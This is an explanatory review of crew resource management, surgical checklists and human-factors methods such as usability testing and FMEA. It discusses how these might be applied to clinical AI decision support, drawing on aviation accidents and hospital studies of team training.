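# Human-factors methods and crew resource management for clinical AI decision support

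## What crew resource management is, and why it is proposed for clinical AI

Crew resource management (CRM) is training and procedures that teach a team to use all its people and information by communicating, checking each other's work and sharing decisions. Airlines developed it for cockpit crews around 1980. It is part of human factors, the study of how people, tasks, tools and organisations interact, which designers use to make work safer. Some clinicians and airline safety staff now want medicine to borrow from both as it adopts clinical AI decision support. This software uses machine learning to give clinicians a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient, and leaves the decision to them.

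### Portland, 1978

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a thump and felt the aircraft swing to the right, and only the nose wheel's indicator light came on. The captain broke off the approach. For about an hour the aircraft circled at 5,000 feet while the crew worked on the gear problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. Then the engines ran out of fuel, one after another, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb six nautical miles short of the airport, killing ten people.

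The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the fuel figures in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The aircraft began circling with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for about an hour. The gauges worked, and at about 17:49 the captain read off 5,000 pounds and remarked that the fuel pump lights were starting to blink. He still planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds left, although sixteen more minutes of flying would burn about 3,500 of the 5,000.

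His crew did speak up about the fuel. The first officer asked about it more than once. The flight engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them low, and later reported that they had about 3,000 pounds "and that's it". The captain replied with instructions about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on touchdown. When the first officer told him they were losing an engine, he asked why.

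The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to what his crew told him about it. It named the other two crew members as a contributing factor because they either did not grasp how critical the fuel was or did not get their concern across. The first officer's remarks stayed indirect until the first engine failed. The flight engineer reported the fuel in pounds, never in minutes of flying time. Apparently nobody was assigned to watch the fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear.

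The history of CRM is messier than surgeons tend to suggest when they trace it to Portland alone, as Rogers (2024) does in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-47*, the NTSB listed five earlier accidents in which either the whole crew had fixed on one problem or a junior officer's input had not reached the captain. It wanted airlines to train captains in participative management and the rest of the crew in assertiveness, and it noted that NASA and several airlines had already started work on the subject. The name CRM dates from NASA's 1979 workshop, *Resource Management on the Flightdeck* (the C first stood for "cockpit"). *Crew resource management in the ICU* (Haerkens, Jenkins and van der Hoeven, 2012) starts instead from the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after a captain began his take-off too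 early and his crew did not challenge him.

The accidents that led to crew resource management shared a central problem that human factors specialists call the authority gradient. This is the difference in rank or perceived expertise that makes one team member reluctant to question another.

### What the training contains

United Airlines launched the first comprehensive American crew resource management course in 1981. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm recount in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that its designers modelled it on a seminar for corporate managers. Pilots in such courses diagnosed their own leadership styles and sometimes played games about surviving on the moon, and some called the training "charm school". Later versions dropped much of the psychology and focused more on the work of flying, including how to brief a crew, divide tasks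 and cross-check. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, list the present content as communication, leadership, teamwork, decision making, workload management, situation awareness, and topics such as fatigue and stress. The law requires the training for flight and cabin crew.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The Portland accident shows why all three parts matter. The crew knew how much fuel they had but, in the NTSB's analysis, failed to relate that amount and the rate of burn to time and to their distance from the runway. CRM's remedy for such a lapse is mutual monitoring. A first officer's main duty is to monitor the captain, and a captain who hears no objection may take silence as agreement.

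By the late 1990s Helmreich's group had recast crew resource management as error management. People will make errors, so a crew needs three lines of defence: avoid the error, trap it before it takes effect, and limit the damage if it gets through. In their example, a pilot enters a wrong waypoint into the flight computer. A careful briefing on the approach makes the mistake less likely, a colleague can trap it by checking the entry before it is executed, and a crew that keeps monitoring its position can still catch it before the aircraft flies into a hillside.

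CRM addresses how crews work together, which is a separate problem from equipment design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 1993) named inadequate system design as one source of error and inadequate design and management of crew tasks as another. In the Portland case, an engineer might have proposed a louder low-fuel warning, while a CRM instructor would have had the captain assign someone to monitor the fuel and taught the flight engineer to say how many minutes remained. The two kinds of remedy can overlap. United had recently changed its fuel gauges to a display that crews had to multiply by 100 or by 1,000, and investigators thought the captain and flight engineer might have mixed up the multipliers at the very end, when the crash was already inevitable. In clinical AI, CRM can help teams catch some of a bad model's errors, but it cannot make the model accurate, so more training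 is the wrong remedy for a poor tool.

Less is known about how well CRM works in aviation than its reputation suggests. Accidents are so rare, and courses differ so much, that Helmreich and colleagues ruled out the accident rate as a measure. They relied instead on attitude surveys and on observers who sat in on ordinary flights. Behaviour improved after courses that included simulator sessions and refreshers, but attitudes slipped back within a few years, and at every airline a small group of pilots rejected the training outright. Pollitt and colleagues report that two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, found that trainees liked CRM and reported better attitudes and behaviour afterwards, but neither review could establish whether organisations became safer. Hospitals that adopted CRM have also had mixed results.

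Helmreich reported that several airlines had taught pilots to verify changes to the flight computer's programming, and to fly by hand in busy airspace rather than reprogram it. Observers on ordinary flights found that a significant percentage of pilots did not follow this advice. The finding bears directly on AI because, even in the industry that invented crew resource management, teaching professionals to check the machine did not reliably make them do it.

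### Three kinds of clinical AI

The tools that fall under clinical AI decision support ask different things of the people who use them.

An image reader marks what looks abnormal on a scan or photograph, such as a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray. The radiologist has the same image and can look again. A deterioration alert runs in the background, using data in the patient's record, and sends a warning when a patient seems to be at risk of, say, sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse or doctor who receives it may be busy with someone else and has to decide whether to go to the bedside. A language model takes a written account of the case and returns a list of possible diagnoses with reasons in fluent prose. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that these reasons may not reflect valid reasoning, and that clinicians may mistake a confident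 wrong answer for an authoritative one.

AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, writes in a brief on AI in healthcare that AI tools are moving deeper into clinical work and that clinicians are shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Very few medical algorithms are fully autonomous, as Ong and colleagues point out, so nearly all of them depend on this review. The arrangement is safe only if people review well, and research on automation gives reasons to doubt that they do.

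### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might accept a false mark on an X-ray, or overlook a visible tumour because the software did not mark it. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it occurs especially when the system is highly reliable. AHRQ notes that, as a result, a model that rarely errs may leave clinicians less able to catch the few errors it does make. Time pressure and heavy workload, which hospitals buy AI tools to relieve, make automation bias worse.

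Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, gets less attention. It means giving correct machine advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a doctor dismisses a true sepsis warning because the last five were false. It matters because teaching clinicians to be suspicious, the obvious remedy for automation bias, can cause it. Training that makes doctors reject more wrong advice but also more right advice may leave patients no better off.

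The captain at Portland under-relied on his colleagues, giving too little weight to the correct information they provided. Thirty-five years later, another crew over-relied on a machine.

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was too high as it descended towards San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. According to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring the aircraft down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, it started to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. Neither he, the instructor supervising him, nor the pilot observing them noticed the change. He later told investigators that he thought the autothrottle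 was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*.

At 500 feet the airspeed was briefly the correct 137 knots, so a pilot who glanced only at that number would have found nothing wrong. But the speed was still falling, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the normal 700 or so. Either the idling engines or the sink rate was reason enough for the crew to abandon the landing and climb away. They recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not begin to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

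Ong and colleagues use the Asiana 214 accident as their main example of misplaced trust in automation, describing a crew that relied fully on a system it had misconfigured. Their account is fair but incomplete. The NTSB listed expectancy, workload, fatigue and automation reliance as reasons the crew failed to monitor the airspeed. Its contributing causes included Boeing's inadequate documentation, Asiana's training and the crew's non-standard communication about the automatic systems. The accident is good evidence that people can lose track of what a machine is doing, but it is nearly useless for measuring how much automation bias alone contributes to accidents, because so much else went wrong on the same approach.

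The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. A designer automates a task because the human operator seems unreliable, and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and automation leaves operators with less practice. They also need that skill when it is hardest to use, since a machine tends to hand back control when conditions are unusual. So the better the automation, the more an organisation may have to invest in operators who rarely use their skills.

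Clinical AI fits this pattern only partly. A decision-support tool can take over noticing a problem, for example by being the first to review a scan or flag possible sepsis, and Bainbridge's argument applies to that part of the job. But the doctor still examines the patient and writes the order, so the tool does not take control as an autopilot does.

### The "digital copilot"

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, published in January 2026, makes the fullest case for borrowing from aviation, though it argues from experience and presents no new data. Its authors work in eye hospitals, university eye departments and Lufthansa's flight safety department. They want clinicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot" rather than as an autopilot, which replaces the human. The copilot contributes consistency and precision, while the clinician remains in command and accountable for the overall judgement. They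 want to avoid high automation with low agency, in which a clinician approves whatever appears on the screen.

Ong and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Institutions should measure how clinicians perform without AI, and set a minimum amount of unaided practice. Pilots already keep up manual flying on quiet flights in good weather. Hospitals could also track how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of over-reliance.
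2. Medical schools and hospitals should teach basic skills first, and perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have them. A trainee who never learns to reason unaided has nothing to fall back on.
3. Professional bodies should agree on the minimum that a clinician must know about AI, including its typical failures and biases, and clinicians should keep that knowledge up to date.
4. Teams should rehearse AI failure in simulation, with unannounced breaks in which the AI is unavailable, and discuss afterwards when they trusted it and why. European rules require 48 hours of simulator training from pilots every three years.
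5. Clinicians should understand what their tool is doing in operational terms, such as which factors raised a risk score. Pilots who lose that understanding reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they regain it.

The five recommendations draw mostly on how airlines train individual pilots to work with automation, and comparatively little on the kind of CRM that the Portland crash made urgent. Simulation involves the team, but none of the five addresses who speaks up when a junior nurse doubts an alert that a senior doctor has accepted, or who monitors the rest of the patient's condition while everyone else discusses the AI's finding.

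The comparison between clinical AI and a copilot has its own weakness. Aircraft automation has explicit limits, such as the maximum crosswind in which pilots may use an automatic landing system, but Ong and colleagues say it is an open question whether engineers can set comparable limits for language models. A human copilot can also learn to state a worry more firmly, which the NTSB asked for after Portland, whereas an AI tool's designers decide how it presents its output. According to Pollitt and colleagues, the aviation industry also has yet to build a CRM for crews that include AI.

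Ong and colleagues offer the parallels between aviation and healthcare as a source of principles to apply where they fit, and write that the parallels are "not intended as a blueprint." They mention that patients vary biologically in ways that aircraft of one type do not, that patients make their own choices, and that aviation has central, well-funded bodies to enforce its safety rules, while healthcare is often fragmented.

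Three further differences determine how much of aviation's practice can carry over. A flight crew usually learns within minutes or hours whether it judged correctly, while a radiologist who accepts a wrong AI reading may not learn for years that a cancer was missed. Pilots who distrust an approach can often climb away and try again, as the Asiana crew could have done at 500 feet, but a surgeon who removes an organ on bad advice cannot reverse the operation. Aviation has also tried to treat honest error as something to report and learn from, whereas a clinician may be held personally responsible for the result of following or overruling an AI tool.

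## What happened when medicine borrowed team training and checklists

In the 1990s, hospitals began sending staff on courses modelled on crew resource management, and after 2009 many also adopted a surgical checklist. For some of these programmes, researchers compared deaths before and after. The studies tested similar practices on similar staff, so although none involved AI, they are the best available guide to how aviation's methods might work when clinicians have an AI tool to check.

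### Four ways to judge a training course

People who evaluate training usually use a scheme that the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick devised in the 1950s. It has four levels. Take a one-day course that teaches operating-room staff to hold a short briefing before each operation:

1. **Reaction** is whether the staff liked the course and found it useful. A form at the end of the day will measure it.
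2. **Learning** is whether they now know or can do something new, or hold different attitudes. Evaluators use tests and questionnaires.
3. **Behaviour** is whether they hold the briefings once they are back at work. Somebody has to go and watch.
4. **Patient outcome** is whether fewer patients die or suffer complications.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A nurse may enjoy the course and pass the test, but be unable to apply the training because the surgeon they work for has no time for briefings.

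The later levels also take more work to measure. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome* (Morgan, Hadi and colleagues, 2015), two trained observers watched 72 operations at a British hospital, some in theatres whose staff had taken an aviation-style course and some in a theatre whose staff had not. That is enough operations to see whether teams behave differently, but too few to compare death rates, because if one patient in a hundred dies, 72 operations will probably produce one death or none. Many evaluators settle for questionnaires. *A human factors intervention in a hospital*, for example, evaluates team training on a Norwegian surgical ward using staff surveys after six and twelve months.

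The Norwegian ward used TeamSTEPPS, which the US Department of Defense and AHRQ released in 2006. It teaches leadership, communication, mutual support and keeping track of the situation. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* (Shoja, Ventura Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the American standard for team training in healthcare. The review also describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by O'Dea and colleagues, which covered CRM-style courses in acute care from 1985 to 2013. Staff liked the courses. In the short term, their knowledge and behaviour improved substantially, and their attitudes improved less. O'Dea and colleagues called for more research on long-term effects and on effects on patients. A later review of studies from 2008 to 2018 found that CRM courses varied widely in content and results, and that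 the evidence for TeamSTEPPS was somewhat stronger.

Shoja and colleagues also write that the evidence for this kind of training is now better in healthcare than in aviation. That may be true, but the evidence from aviation is weak.

Training can also produce good results on the early levels of evaluation without a significant effect on the last. Haerkens and colleagues cite a study of operating theatres in which aviation-style training improved attitudes and teamwork but had no significant effect on how long operations took or how long patients stayed in hospital. Doctors were especially resistant, and staff found debriefing and challenging authority the hardest parts to adopt. A course may therefore not get a junior doctor to question an AI finding that the consultant has accepted.

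### Fewer deaths in the veterans' hospitals

The best evidence that team training can save lives comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest integrated health system in the United States. It required its surgical hospitals to do the training from January 2007. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned to challenge each other about safety risks and to use a checklist for briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. Trainers then coached the staff by telephone every few months for a year.

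The VHA could not train every hospital at once, so some were still waiting when others had finished. Neily, Mills and colleagues used the waiting hospitals as a comparison group in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), which analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals. In the 74 trained hospitals, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations, a drop of 18%. In the 34 untrained hospitals, they fell from 15 to 14, a drop of 7% that could have been chance. After matching hospitals with similar starting points, the researchers estimated that the decline was about 50% greater with training than without. They also found 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for every extra quarter a hospital spent in the programme.

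Both groups finished at 14, but the trained hospitals had started out worse, and hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. The order of training was also not random. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates according to how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that trained early may have been the keenest to improve. Neily and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and matching can correct only for measured differences.

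It is also unclear which part of the programme produced the benefit. At their final interviews, only 35 of the 74 trained hospitals reported better communication among operating-room staff, while 44 reported better use of equipment. Teams described learning at a briefing that a patient was on blood thinners, but they also used debriefings to get broken instruments fixed and spare sets ordered. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better-stocked operating rooms.

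### The surgical checklist, in eight hospitals and then in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The staff introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient's identity and the procedure, and go over what might go wrong. At the end they confirm that they have counted the needles and sponges.

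In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11% to 7%.

The study had no comparison hospitals. The researchers kept it under a year, which left little time for gradual improvements in surgery to affect the result, and they argued reasonably that no such trend would nearly halve deaths so quickly. They were less sure they could rule out the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know someone is studying them. The death figures also rest on small numbers, roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after. In the four hospitals in high-income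 countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

At the hospital that improved most after adopting the checklist, better antibiotic timing probably explains most of the gain. The complication rate there fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, and nearly all of the drop was in wound infections. Over the same period, the share of patients who got preventive antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Yet no patient, before or after, received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked. Haynes and colleagues note that three of the eight hospitals had to stop giving the antibiotics on the ward, where delays were common.

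Health systems adopted the checklist quickly. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks of the results. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, so researchers could test the checklist across a whole province.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The complication rate was almost unchanged, at 3.86% before and 3.82% after. No hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

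The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't prove that checklists are useless. A 20% reduction would be well worth having. About 60% of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were eye surgery, so there were few deaths to prevent. For these patients, though, the results rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the original study.

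Other hospitals' results have been just as uneven. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, includes an American programme that covered 6,935 operations. The infection rate fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after bowel surgery but rose from 7.4% to 13.9% after heart surgery, although that rise could have been due to chance. Mortality did not improve.

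### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from study design. Most of the studies compare the same hospitals before and after a programme. If deaths were already falling for other reasons, the whole fall looks like an effect of the programme.

Suppose a group of hospitals performs 10,000 operations a year and 200 of the patients die. Better anaesthesia and intensive care are reducing deaths by 10% a year, so 180 patients would die the next year without training. If training prevents 5% of those deaths, 171 patients will die. A researcher who compares 171 with 200 will report a 14.5% reduction, almost three times the true effect, and credit the training with saving 29 lives when it saved 9. Even if the training had done nothing, the researcher would have reported a 10% reduction.

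The two effects multiply to give 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. With a comparison group, a researcher can estimate the 0.90 and divide by it to recover the 0.95. The same calculation with the VHA's death rates (14/17 divided by 14/15) gives about 0.88, so the training would have cut deaths by about 12%, not 18%. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the plausible range for the untrained hospitals ran from a 20% fall to a 6% rise. On these figures alone, they might have improved as much as the trained hospitals, although the matched analysis favoured training.

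*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues in which deaths fell significantly both with and without team training, with no significant difference between the two groups. A before-and-after comparison of the trained group alone would have made the training look effective. The trial was too imprecise to establish whether training reduced deaths, and the reviewers thought its methods were flawed, but it gives good reason to doubt that training caused a fall in deaths when a study has no comparison group.

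*Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG*, a before-and-after study of heart bypass surgery in Brazil, claims that training in non-surgical skills, combined with coaching, reduced deaths by 61.7%. It also credits New York State's publication of surgical results with a 65.7% reduction in hospital deaths. If publishing results can reduce deaths that much, it is hard to know how much of the Brazilian improvement came from the training.

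Study design cannot explain the Ontario result, though. Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after comparison, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was, but they found no significant benefit.

One explanation is that people ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the study's accompanying editorial, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach suggested that a mandate might not work where hospitals had not accepted the idea, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*.

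This explanation is plausible, but a checklist's defenders can use it to excuse any failure. Almost all the Ontario hospitals also supported the checklist's introduction with an educational programme or other special effort. And for a government deciding whether to mandate a checklist, it hardly matters whether the checklist would work if everyone used it properly, because a mandate can't ensure that busy people will use it that way.

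Some of the checklist's original developers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, write that results across whole populations have been uneven and that surgical teams must change their behaviour for the checklist to work. They built a twelve-part programme around the checklist for hospitals in South Carolina. Participation was voluntary, so keen hospitals were probably more likely to join, and a government could not use their results to predict how the rest would do.

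Programmes also differ in whether they change the work itself. A lecture on communication does not change where antibiotics are kept or repair broken instruments. The two studies with the most striking results both included practical changes of this kind. Urbach and colleagues observed that, among earlier checklist studies, only those that included team training or a broader safety system had matched the WHO results. This does not prove that the practical changes caused the improvements, but I would not expect much from a programme without them.

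Gains can also fade. In a study by Forse and colleagues, deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training, then rose to 1.5% a year later, according to the review that describes the Duclos trial.

### The case against copying aviation

Some critics think aviation is the wrong model for medicine, and their simplest argument is that the jobs differ. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* (Marshall and Flanagan, 2010) points out that much of the evidence for team training comes from military units and flight crews who work together for long periods. An emergency team may meet for the first time around the patient and have to decide who does what during the crisis. The paper concludes that hospitals should train individuals to work in any team. The contrast is weaker for airlines than for the military, since large airlines routinely pair pilots who have never met.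 They can work together because they have learned the same procedures, which hospital staff often have not.

A more serious objection is that hospitals copied the visible parts of aviation safety and left out what supports them. Aviation regulators prescribe what CRM courses must cover and set rules for refresher training, but Haerkens and colleagues wrote in 2012 that medical CRM had no international standard. Pilots may not be on duty for more than 60 hours in any seven days, and in 2015 an Air France flight from Paris to New York diverted to Manchester to stay within the rules on working hours. Many European hospital staff work shifts of more than 12 hours and weeks of more than 48, despite regulations meant to prevent it, and a checklist will do less for an exhausted team.

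Jeff Durney, a former pilot who now works in healthcare, wrote *Patients Aren't Planes* for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. He writes that pilots trust their procedures because airlines have developed them over many years and revise them after incidents. He thinks medicine can learn from aviation, but that simply copying its practices will not make hospitals safer.

The defenders mostly accept that medicine has to adapt what it borrows. Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023), a group that includes anaesthetists and an Air France captain, acknowledge in *Safety in Healthcare* that some teams reject aviation as a model. They respond by looking at particular tools. Pilots repeat an instruction back instead of saying "OK", and a nurse can do the same with the name and dose of a drug. One pilot confirms the settings the other has entered, and at the group's cancer hospital a nurse who programs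 a morphine pump asks a colleague to check it against the prescription. They say that showing a vial's label to the person about to use it recently prevented an injection of plain water instead of saline.

This is a better defence than a general comparison between hospitals and cockpits, because a hospital can identify the error each tool is meant to catch and check whether it does. But an anecdote about one vial is weak evidence, and Fuzier and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that later studies validated the surgical checklist, since the Ontario study did not.

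### What this record predicts for AI

Ong and colleagues note that medicine has already borrowed surgical checklists and time-outs from aviation. This precedent is a reason to try their proposals for AI, but little reason to assume the proposals will work. All the evidence in this section comes from medicine without AI, mostly from surgery, so applying it to AI is a forecast.

Clinicians will probably like courses on working with AI and feel more confident afterwards. Hospitals should give this little weight, since staff also liked team-training courses that had no measurable benefit for patients. They would learn more by measuring whether clinicians catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct advice.

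If a hospital requires doctors to tick a box confirming they have reviewed the AI's output, it will soon record nearly 100% compliance. The Ontario figures suggest that this rate will be a very poor measure of how carefully doctors reviewed the output. A requirement to write down a finding available only from the scan would be harder to meet without looking at the scan, but it would take more time.

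Programmes that change how the work is done are more likely to succeed than a lecture on automation bias. For a sepsis alert, this might mean deciding which nurse responds, giving that nurse time to go to the bedside and fixing the delays in laboratory results that cause false alarms.

The first published results will probably overstate the benefits of training, because enthusiastic hospitals will go first and many will compare their results only with their own earlier ones. AI makes that comparison even less reliable, because a vendor may update the model during the study. If errors then fall, the researchers will not know whether the training or the new software caused the drop.

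The VHA's programme suggests a practical way around this. Few hospitals can train all their staff at once, so some wards will have to wait. If the hospital draws lots for the training order and gives every ward the same version of the AI, the waiting wards become a fair comparison group at little extra cost. The hospital should also keep measuring for at least a year after the training ends, because Forse's gains soon began to slip.

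## Studying the work and its hazards before an AI tool is introduced

After their training, surgical teams in the veterans' hospitals used debriefings to get broken instruments fixed. A hospital can look for such problems before it introduces an AI tool. It would start by watching how staff do the job now, then test the tool with the people who will use it, work out what could go wrong, and try it on a small number of patients under supervision.

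Suppose an intensive care unit wants software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluid and, if that is not enough, with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and doctors still debate how to balance the two treatments. Every hour, the software would use the patient's record to recommend a dose of each. A doctor would accept or change the recommendation, and a nurse would set the pumps.

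### Watching the work

An observer follows nurses and doctors through ordinary shifts, including nights and weekends, and asks why they do things the way they do. From these notes the observer draws a process map, which lists each step, who does it and what information they need. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Choudhury, 2022) describes a widely used model called SEIPS, which covers people, technology, tasks and the environment. On the sepsis unit, the observer might find that nurses measure blood pressure on time but enter it late when they are busy, a delay that the written protocol would not show. The AI adviser would then be working from old readings.

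Errors in radiotherapy come more often from workflow than from equipment or software, according to an American task group cited in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from CIEHF, the British professional body for human factors, describes an example involving AI. Google Health had built a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, and in a retrospective test it was about as accurate as specialists. Google's researchers then watched clinics in Thailand use it. Lighting varied between clinics, so some photographs were poor, and the system rejected many that a human could have read. Staff retook photographs several times while patients waited, and they sent some patients to specialists unnecessarily. When the internet slowed, a queue built up.

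Google's team saw all this after the clinics had adopted the system. An earlier visit could have revealed the dim rooms and the slow internet, but probably not how often the software would reject a photograph. Any observation done before a tool is introduced has this limit, because the tool then changes the job.

The white paper sets out eight principles, which an observer could use as headings for notes:

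1. **Situation awareness.** The tool should help staff understand what is happening and not erode that understanding.
2. **Workload.** AI can add work as well as remove it, so someone should assess both.
3. **Automation bias.** The hospital needs a plan to stop people relying on the tool uncritically.
4. **Explanation and trust.** The tool should explain its behaviour and let users query it.
5. **Human–AI teaming.** The tool should behave like a good team member and help the team keep a shared picture of the patient.
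6. **Training.** Staff need chances to practise their own skills, and a basic understanding of how the AI works.
7. **Relationships between staff and patients.** AI may, for instance, move staff away from the bedside.
8. **Ethical issues.** These include fairness, privacy, patients' autonomy, and the balance of benefit and harm.

CIEHF intended its white paper to start a conversation rather than serve as a how-to guide, so the principles don't include thresholds, and a hospital still has to decide how much extra work is too much. The white paper also recommends explanations as a guard against automation bias. This is optimistic for language models, given Ong and colleagues' warning about fluent but wrong answers.

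### Testing the tool with the people who will use it

For a usability test, the hospital or the manufacturer needs a working prototype, realistic cases, and nurses and doctors like those who will use the tool. The testers give each participant a task, perhaps with a ringing telephone in the background, and watch without helping. They record every error and near-error and then ask the participant what happened. If a doctor misread a rate in millilitres per hour as a total volume, for example, the designers would change the display.

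For medical devices, this is mostly the manufacturer's job. The international standard IEC 62366-1 asks manufacturers to describe the intended users and settings, identify errors in use that could cause harm, test early designs, and then test the finished interface. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires them to reduce the risk of such errors as far as possible. In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises including at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final test. But US law does not count some decision-support software as a device if clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A hospital that buys an exempt product should ask whether anyone has tested it with users.

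Testing with 15 people is enough to find common errors. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, the test has about a 79% chance of showing it at least once. The chance falls to about 14% if only one user in a hundred would make it.

Ordinary usability tests can also miss automation bias, because a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation correctly and then follows it has used the software as the designer intended. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) complain in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* that current device rules give little guidance on such problems. Testers can check for automation bias by including some wrong recommendations among the cases and seeing who notices them.

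### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the most common way to look for hazards in advance. Aerospace and car manufacturers used it widely before hospitals took it up in the 1990s. A team with members from each part of the process goes through the process map and asks how and why each step could fail, and what would happen to the patient if it did.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how a team scores possible failures. The team usually rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for detectability, where a 10 means that staff would be very unlikely to notice it. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number, then starts with the highest numbers and recommends ways to prevent those failures or make them easier to spot.

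For the sepsis adviser, part of the result might look like this. All the scores are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser recommends more fluid for an overloaded patient because the record omits fluid given in the emergency department | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| The adviser uses an old blood pressure reading and recommends a slightly wrong dose | 5 | 8 | 5 | 200 |
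| The recommendation appears a few minutes late | 3 | 9 | 7 | 189 |

The first failure could fill a patient's lungs with fluid, yet it gets the same score as a short delay and a lower score than a slightly wrong dose. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives a related example, in which the electronic record leaves out fluid lost through the skin and breath, and the software recommends more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

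The arithmetic is at fault because the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. If the team had labelled life-threatening harm 10 instead of 9, the danger would be the same, but the first failure would score 210 and move above the old blood pressure reading. Shebl and colleagues give another example. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points when the other ratings are both 8, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 when the others are 3 and 8.

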